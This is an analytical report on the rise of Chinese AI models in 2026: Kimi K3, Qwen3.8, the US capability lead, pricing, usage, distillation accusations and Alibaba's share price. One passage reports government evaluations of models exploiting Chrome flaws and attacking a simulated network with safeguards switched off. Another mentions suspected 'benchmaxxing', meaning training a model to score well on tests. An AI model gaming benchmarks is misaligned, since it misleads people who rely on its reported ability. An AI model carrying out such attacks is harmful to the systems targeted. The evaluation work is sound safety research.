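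On that reading, the published weights of K3 and Qwen3.8 would stay available because they were public before the draft appeared. A new open model that used a listed technology might need the government's permission first, even if the procedure is simple. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

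In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company may still publish the weights, as it did with Qwen3.8 after the hosted version was already on sale, but it had promised open weights for Qwen3.8 in the July post that announced that model.

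## Did the launches end the US lead, as some of the press said?

The launches shortened the US lead but did not end it. After Kimi K3 came out, estimates of the lead in ability ranged from a few weeks to about five months, compared with four to eight months earlier in the year. American companies also still had far more computing power. Before either launch, they already had no lead in price, and Chinese models had overtaken American ones on one popular marketplace for developers.

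### What the press wrote

The boldest headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Axios cited K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, its lower price and the coming release of its weights. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and Axios wrote that this lead "may have collapsed". But much of the article was about a different claim, that customers may prefer a model that is nearly the best if it costs less and can run on their own machines. That can be true while American companies still make the best models. Another Axios article, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, used the milder phrase "all but erased".

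Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, nearly agreed with the headline. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted his estimate that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks".

The Economist focused more on business, describing American developers that spend heavily on each new model only to stay a few steps ahead of rivals that give theirs away. It still judged K3 slightly less capable than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, covered Americans who had switched to Chinese models. Within days of K3's launch, Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Firefox maker Mozilla, was using it for much of his working day and found it "snappier" than Fable.

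Other coverage was cautious. Scientific American placed K3 among the strongest models but found no proof that it had passed the leading American models. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said that K3 was good but that GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, was better and cheaper. MarketWatch also reported suspicions on social media of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to score well on benchmarks even if that makes it worse at real work.

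Nearly all of this was based on K3. The Economist gave Alibaba's preview one sentence, which attributed the "second only to Fable" ranking to the company, and the Associated Press gave it one line. Alibaba released the preview without scores, so it was not evidence of the model's ability, but it suggested that more large Chinese models would be free to download. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that Alibaba's promise of open weights mattered for that reason.

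### How to measure a lead in months

Researchers usually measure the lead in time. They take a new Chinese model's score, find the first American model that reached the same score, and count the time between the two releases. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

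CAISI combines many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical method also used to mark school exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points, because its odds would rise from 1:1 to 10:1.

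The eight-month estimate that Axios cited came from the same centre, which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and published its evaluation on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier (the best available at a given time) was American throughout that period. In a separate comparison from May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

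These figures also show that DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) exaggerated the catch-up. DW wrote that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months "in the blink of an eye". The largest gap since 2023 was 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The estimated gap can vary by months depending on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a pre-K3 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can't see the questions in a private benchmark, so they can't train on them, even by accident.

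CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. PortBench may be harder in ways that favour GPT-5.5, but a gap that size is a good reason to distrust estimates that use only public tests.

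### How far behind was K3?

Lambert thought K3 had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Raschka (2026) later found a similar gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over long periods. On that index, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on July 27, because a publicly available closed model had reached the same score around April 23. The gap was 84 days counting from July 16, when customers could first use K3.

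Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" is defensible on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where K3 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka gives June 9 as Fable 5's release date. If Fable 5 was the first public model to pass K3's score, K3 was about five weeks behind. The estimate is fragile, because a one-point difference on the index can change the lag from nearly three months to five weeks.

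| Source | What it compared | US or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, July 8 | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open with closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| Lambert, Interconnects | K3 with US models | 3–5 months |
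| Raschka | K3 with closed models, July 27 | 95 days |
| Fedasiuk, quoted by Shen | K3 with US models | Weeks |

The one official evaluation of K3 covered only hacking and did not estimate the overall US lead in months. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published it on July 23 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

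In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network through 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. The evaluation shows a clear American lead in one skill, and K3 leads in another, front-end coding, but neither lead is a good measure of overall ability.

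### Price

The July launches did not end a US lead in price, because cheaper Chinese models were already on sale. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, lists a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model at $15, but its combination of near-frontier performance and a price less than a third of Fable 5's was new.

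Gordon says Chinese companies can charge less because electricity is cheaper in many places, some developers accept thin profits to win customers, and companies have had to make their models efficient because chips are scarce. Ameya Kanitkar, a founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, adds that Anthropic's prices have to cover its research, while someone who runs a downloaded model pays only for chips and energy. Large hosts may also owe Moonshot or Alibaba a share of their revenue.

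American developers could also compete on price. In October Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Who was using Chinese models?

The best usage figures come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. In May, its customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese developers as from the top American ones. The Economist reported that use of American models rose by two-thirds in June, while use of Chinese models tripled. If the two started out equal, the Chinese share of their combined total rose from half to about 64% in a month, before Moonshot launched K3.

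American companies were part of the shift. According to Gordon, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter in one week in July. In mid-July the five most popular models on the site were all Chinese. Alibaba was not among the six Chinese companies in the top ten, which were Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

OpenRouter is popular with developers who like to switch between models, and its figures don't include purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also makes cheap models' share of the market look larger than counting spending would. At Gordon's prices, an output token from Fable 5 brings in more than 50 times as much money as one from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so Chinese models could easily account for most of the tokens but less than half of the spending.

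Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to the Chinese Kimi and GLM models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service since at least 2025. It told Fortune that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all open and hosted by approved American providers.

K3 brought Moonshot many new users, though the evidence is app downloads, which reflect curiosity more than lasting use. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after the launch, three times as many as the week before, the Associated Press reported. About 86,000 of those downloads were in the US.

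Washington had helped Chinese developers find customers when it tried in June to restrict Fable 5 to American citizens. The Economist reported that the model was unavailable worldwide for three weeks, while Gordon described a brief cut-off for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Krikorian called the episode a "shot across the bow". Within days, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 with a post arguing that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Gordon that the restriction had "really backfired" because governments such as Singapore's and India's could no longer rely on access.

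### Computing power

The American lead was safest in computing power, where US export controls on advanced AI chips helped to protect it. Lambert, who had met part of the Kimi team in China, joked with them that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. He wrote that they were shocked. He also estimated that Chinese developers had raised orders of magnitude less money than American ones.

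K3 showed that limited computing power had not held Moonshot back much. Lambert thought Chinese companies could use more of what they had for training, because until recently they had fewer customers to serve. Catching up is also cheaper than going first, since the leader pays for the experiments that fail. This cost advantage would shrink if a Chinese company took the lead and had to find the next advance itself.

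Chinese chips may eventually weaken the American advantage. The delivery company Meituan claimed that it trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, entirely on Chinese processors. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began. Even so, the pause in K3 subscriptions showed that Moonshot was still short of computing power.

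### Did American companies have better models in reserve?

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos 5, and Axios noted that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 were on the way. The American lead was therefore probably longer than comparisons of public models suggest. Moonshot may also have had unreleased work, but it had less computing power to produce it.

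Axios replied that the lead would not last, because China had shown it could close a gap quickly. That is a reason to expect later American leads to be short, but it doesn't show that the lead had ended in July. Opus 5 was already on sale when Alibaba launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max in early August.

### Was K3 copied from Fable 5?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, according to DW.

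Those exchanges took place before Fable 5 came out, so they can't show that Moonshot copied it. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and using it on Fable while developing K3.

Moonshot AI had denied the rumour a day earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who heads its enterprise business, said that K3's progress came mainly from original changes to its architecture, not from copying an existing model. Huang also credited a training method that, according to the company, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as it normally would from 40 trillion. These claims don't rule out distillation, because a company can train a model with an original architecture on another model's answers.

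华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xia answered Kratsios's post with a joke. Xia said that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by building a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 had first come out in June, and July 1 was probably the day it returned after the three-week withdrawal. A company could also add another model's answers late in training, without starting again. Still, the short interval makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5.

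Several people with no reason to flatter Moonshot agreed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Lambert thought distillation made a relatively small contribution at most. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT systems. But by September 30, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

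On July 27, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as a double standard without evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). There was at least one public example, Thinking Machines, which had used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for Inkling. That case differs from the fraud Anthropic alleges, because Moonshot offers K2.5 for others to build on.

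How much Moonshot relied on distillation matters more for predicting its progress than for judging how good K3 was in July. Customers get the same answers however Moonshot trained the model. But if K3 depended heavily on Fable 5, Moonshot would find it hard to overtake the companies it was learning from, and better protection of American models would slow it down.

### Restricted chips

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers, located in Thailand, with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips (Quartz, 2026). Axios described the smuggling of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies as extensive, and Lambert had also heard that Chinese developers were getting round the controls to obtain a meaningful amount of computing power.

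If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence that Chinese companies can reach the frontier without American hardware. But that would not restore the American lead, because the controls on that hardware are useful only as far as Washington can enforce them.

### The dispute over restricting Chinese models

The Trump administration tried to distinguish open models from alleged theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned "large-scale, covert" distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did the latter and put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listing a company would effectively cut off American access to its models unless the government granted a licence. Officials had also considered warning American companies off Chinese models,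 or making anyone who hosted one liable for security breaches.

Misuse is a stronger argument for restrictions than national rivalry. A company that hosts its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Once the company publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. The British and American testers found that, even before Moonshot published the weights, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3's skills were limited, and the simulated network had no defenders, but later open models were more capable. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks.

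Ball's objection to open weights was economic. In a post that Scientific American quoted, Ball warned that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow the development of AI. Lambert accepted this part of the argument. In Lambert's account, strong free models force companies such as OpenAI to charge less, which leaves them less profit to spend on better models. Investors then expect smaller profits and put in less money.

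Lambert nevertheless thought the effect was good for society because cheaper models spread faster through the economy, fewer companies control the technology, and people have more time to deal with its dangers. Ball's employer has an interest in the outcome, although Lambert described Ball as personally supportive of open models. The two mostly disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is worth more than wider use of existing models.

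Lambert also argued that a ban would make Americans less safe. Attackers abroad would still have the Chinese models, while American defenders would have to use domestic ones that refuse many security tasks. This argument is persuasive against a ban on using models that are already public, since nobody can take those back, but weaker against efforts to stop developers from publishing more dangerous ones. Lambert accepted that it is safer if the best models stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear.

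Many businesses opposed restrictions because they wanted to keep their access to Chinese open models. The Chinese ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut it off.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap by December

Moonshot responded to the misuse worry in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%.

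Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Willison reported that it also came second to Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, with 55 against 58.

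K3.1 Pro did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by signs of success or failure in people's sessions with AI agents, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. It was the best open-weight model but ranked 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). This supports the suspicion that benchmarks make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than users find them.

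K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, down from 95 days for K3. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out at the start of September. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had come out. The best public closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, and K3.1 Pro scored 337.

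China was ahead among models that anyone can download. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was released on December 1 and scored 323. Fable 5 had reached about that level 177 days before Raschka's comparison, which put Ergo roughly three months behind K3.1 Pro.

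## Why did Alibaba's shares rise on July 20?

The Qwen3.8 preview probably helped, but other causes are likely too. Alibaba's New York shares closed 4.7% higher on Monday, July 20, after falling about 2% on Friday, but the gain had disappeared by Thursday. Two Chinese companies that mainly sell computing services rose about as much as Alibaba on Monday.

### From Hong Kong to New York

Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong and New York, and Hong Kong opened first. The shares were up more than 5% there at one point on Monday morning, according to 东方财富网's *国产大模型密集上新 阿里港股一度涨超5%* (2026). They closed 3.7% higher, McCabe (2026) reported for Dow Jones in *Alibaba s'invite parmi les pionniers de l'IA avec son modèle Qwen3.8 Max*.

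The "nearly 4%" gain reported in headlines came from premarket trading in New York. Webull's *Why Is Alibaba Stock Gaining Monday?* put the shares at $119.53, up 3.97%, which implies a Friday close of about $114.97.

Premarket prices are weak evidence because few people trade at that hour, so a modest order can move the price, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is usually wider than during the day. Alibaba's premarket price in New York also mostly reflected the same reaction as its 3.7% rise in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong exchange closes at 4 a.m. New York time in summer, just as premarket trading begins, so New York traders already knew about that rise.

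The early gain lasted through Monday and grew slightly. The shares closed at $120.34, according to Wilder (2026) in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Stock Price Down 2%*. By Thursday they were below Friday's close, at $114.09, according to Garza (2026) in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Shares Down 2.1%*.

The table shows Alibaba's New York share price on some days around the two launches. Prices marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes.

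| Date | Change | Price | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | +10.6% | $108.56 | – |
| July 15 | +4.8% | $117.70 | China approves Apple Intelligence |
| July 16 | −0.2% | about $117.50 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| July 17 | about −2.2% | about $114.97 | AI shares fall worldwide |
| July 20 | +4.7% | $120.34 | First trading day after the Qwen preview |
| July 21 | −2.0% | about $117.97 | – |
| July 23 | −2.1% | $114.09 | – |
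| July 31 | +5.3% | $122.44 | Last trading day before the Qwen3.8-Max launch |

### How much of the rise was Alibaba's own?

Some of any share's daily movement comes from the market as a whole. Webull reports that Alibaba was up 3.97% when Nasdaq futures, contracts on an index of mostly American technology companies, were up 0.68%. Subtracting the market's rise from Alibaba's, which is the simplest adjustment, leaves about 3.3 percentage points.

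Other Chinese companies are a better comparison. The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the US, rose 0.9% on July 20, according to 每日经济新闻's *中概股多数上涨，纳斯达克中国金龙指数涨0.9%* (2026). Alibaba rose 4.7% over the full day, 3.8 percentage points more than the index.

But the companies in that index did not move together. The electric car maker XPeng fell more than 2%. Kingsoft Cloud rose more than 5%, the data centre operator VNET nearly 4%, and Alibaba's e-commerce rival JD.com more than 3%. Compared with those three, Alibaba's rise was ordinary. Investors may have been buying Chinese cloud companies in general, perhaps because two large new models would need a lot of computing power. The Qwen preview could have contributed, but so could K3, which was so popular that Moonshot had to stop selling new subscriptions the day before.

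An event study would make the adjustment more carefully. Researchers first look at a long run of ordinary days, often several months, and estimate how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate the "abnormal return", the part of the day's change that this relationship does not predict:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + β Rₘₜ)

Rₜ is the share's change on day t and Rₘₜ is the market's. α is the share's average daily change when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Simply subtracting the market's change from the share's assumes that α is 0 and β is 1. If Alibaba's β against the Nasdaq were 1.5, the market would explain about one percentage point of the premarket rise, leaving roughly 2.9 points unexplained.

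The study would then compare the abnormal return with the share's usual unexplained movement, because a 4% rise is more unusual for a stable share than for a volatile one. Alibaba's shares were very volatile that month. On July 8 they were up 10.6% during the day, on course for their largest gain since August 2025, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026). Even if the shares had not moved on any other day in July, the changes in the table would imply a standard deviation (a measure of typical daily variation) of about 2.9% for the month.

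By that measure, 3.8 points is about 1.3 standard deviations. If daily changes followed a normal distribution, a move at least that large in either direction would occur on about one day in five. This rough estimate probably overstates how common such a move is, because July contained several days with important news. Measured against a quieter period with a standard deviation below 1.9%, the same rise would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but that would not show which piece of news caused it.

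### The sell-off after Kimi K3

On Friday, July 17, AI shares fell sharply around the world. McCabe attributed the fall to K3 and to fears of another "DeepSeek moment". In early 2025, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had set off a sell-off in technology shares, as investors worried that American companies were spending too much on AI. K3 revived that worry because Moonshot had come close to the best American models with far less computing power, which might mean less demand for expensive chips.

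Gordon reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 1.6%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value over a period Gordon doesn't specify, and was briefly worth less than Apple.

The fall probably had other causes besides K3. Adams (2026) wrote in *U.S. Stocks Attempt to Rebound On Monday, Oil Trades Near One-Month High* that investors in Asia were reducing their holdings of chip and AI shares for the third week in a row, so the selling had begun before Moonshot launched the model. Tensions in the Middle East were also rising.

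US chipmakers recovered some of their losses on Monday, more likely as a rebound after heavy selling than because of Alibaba's announcement. Adams described investors in Europe returning to chip shares that had recently fallen. McCabe wrote that markets had generally welcomed the announcement, but if one strong Chinese model with open weights was bad for chipmakers on Friday, a second should not have been good for them on Monday. The recovery did not extend to Seoul, where the market dropped 4.5% that day.

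Alibaba's shares had fallen on Friday too, so part of Monday's rise may have been a rebound. They rose only about 2.4% between Thursday's close and Monday's. News about the mainland Chinese market may also have influenced trading in Hong Kong. That day, 东方财富网 carried headlines about state-backed investors supporting the mainland market and the securities regulator planning a meeting on market stability.

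### Old news about Apple

Webull also attributed the rise to Beijing's approval of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices. But *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that China's internet regulator had already approved the service on Wednesday, July 15. Alibaba confirmed the same day that Qwen would power the features for users in China. Baidu was also working with Apple.

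Investors had already reacted that Wednesday, when Alibaba's shares rose about 4% before the New York market opened, almost the same as their premarket rise on July 20. The shares went as high as $121.22 and were up 4.8% at $117.70 in the last trades recorded in *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Trading 4.8% Higher* (Rich, 2026). Trading volume was 64% above average. By Friday's close, the shares had lost about half of Wednesday's gain.

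Webull cited a Bloomberg report from Sunday, July 19, which may have reminded investors of the deal or given new details. But the approval was public well before the weekend, so it is a weak explanation for Monday's rise. The benefits to Alibaba were also slow to arrive. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported a further clearance on October 14, and Apple had still not launched the service in mainland China by then.

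### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

K3 competes with Qwen for customers, but Alibaba is also one of Moonshot's investors. If Moonshot becomes more valuable, so does Alibaba's holding. A stock market listing would give the stake a public price and make it easier to sell. Moonshot could also buy more cloud computing, which Alibaba sells.

The finanzen.ch article *Alibaba-Aktie steigt* (2026) gave this explanation in its July 20 headline and cited a Bloomberg report that Moonshot planned to list within six months. The timing fits better than that of the Apple approval, although a possible Hong Kong listing had been public knowledge since June.

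Moonshot did move quickly toward a listing. In early September, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the company had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Before filing, Moonshot had to unwind a corporate structure with an overseas holding company. A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was considering a second listing in Shanghai.

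China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) does not give the size of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, but the size that would explain the rise can still be calculated.

Alibaba was worth $358 billion when its shares traded at $150.06, according to Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd*. If the number of shares had not changed much, it was worth about $274 billion at the July 17 price, and the 4.7% rise added nearly $13 billion. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $30 billion in June to $50 billion in September. If investors had foreseen that whole increase on July 20, each 10% of Moonshot that Alibaba owned would have added $2 billion, or 0.7%, to Alibaba's value. A one-third stake would have added 2.4%. Alibaba would have had to own about 64% of Moonshot for its stake to explain the entire rise, which is implausible because Moonshot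 has so many other large investors.

Alibaba's share price after K3's launch doesn't support this explanation either. If K3's success was good for Alibaba on balance, its shares should have risen at launch. They slipped 0.17% on Thursday, July 16, while the Golden Dragon index gained 1.79% (第一财经, *热门中概股多数上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨1.79%*, 2026), and they fell again on Friday. Friday's fall is hard to interpret because of the worldwide sell-off, but Thursday's figures suggest that investors saw K3 more as competition than as a gain on an investment. The stake may explain a small part of Monday's rise.

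### The larger rise on August 3

Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong on August 3, when the company launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max and published test results. Outlook Business' *Alibaba Unveils Largest AI Model Yet, DeepSeek Undercuts Rivals On Price* attributed the rise to the launch. Investors may have given more weight to the published scores than to the July claim of second place.

Part of Monday's rise in Hong Kong may have been a delayed response to trading in New York. *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Trading Up 5.3%* (Walen, 2026) reports that the New York shares gained 5.3% on Friday, July 31. The Hong Kong exchange was closed during those hours and couldn't react until Monday. If Hong Kong's Friday prices didn't already include any of New York's gain, catching up would leave a rise of only about 1.6% for the launch. Some investors may have bought on Friday because they expected the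 launch, but share prices alone can't show that.

### Citi's case for Alibaba

Citi analyst Alicia Yap argued in a July 20 note that the two launches showed the Chinese AI race speeding up, with companies repeatedly outdoing one another. In Yap's view, long-term success will take enormous resources, talented staff and loyal paying customers. Companies that have everything from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, such as Alibaba, might therefore be better placed to lead.

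July's share prices give the argument some support. Z.ai, which depends much more on its models than Alibaba does, lost 40% of its value in the two days after K3 came out, and finanzen.ch reported that MiniMax's shares also fell. If a new model can overtake the last one within weeks, a company that sells little else is vulnerable. Alibaba can also earn money by renting computers to whichever company is ahead, and the gains at Kingsoft Cloud and VNET on July 20 are consistent with that.

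But Z.ai's shares were priced so high that almost any bad news could have caused a steep fall. Gordon reports that they had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July and that the company's market value at times exceeded $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was only $106 million. Tencent also owns a cloud business, yet its US-traded shares fell 3.5% on July 21, compared with 2% for Alibaba, according to 第一财经's *热门中概股以跌为主，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收跌0.68%* (2026).

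Yap's argument is about the long term, so a few days of trading can't settle it. Moonshot has no large cloud business of its own, yet its valuation rose by two-thirds between June and September. But Ruberry attributed Moonshot's interest in two listings partly to a need for cash, which is the kind of disadvantage Yap had in mind.
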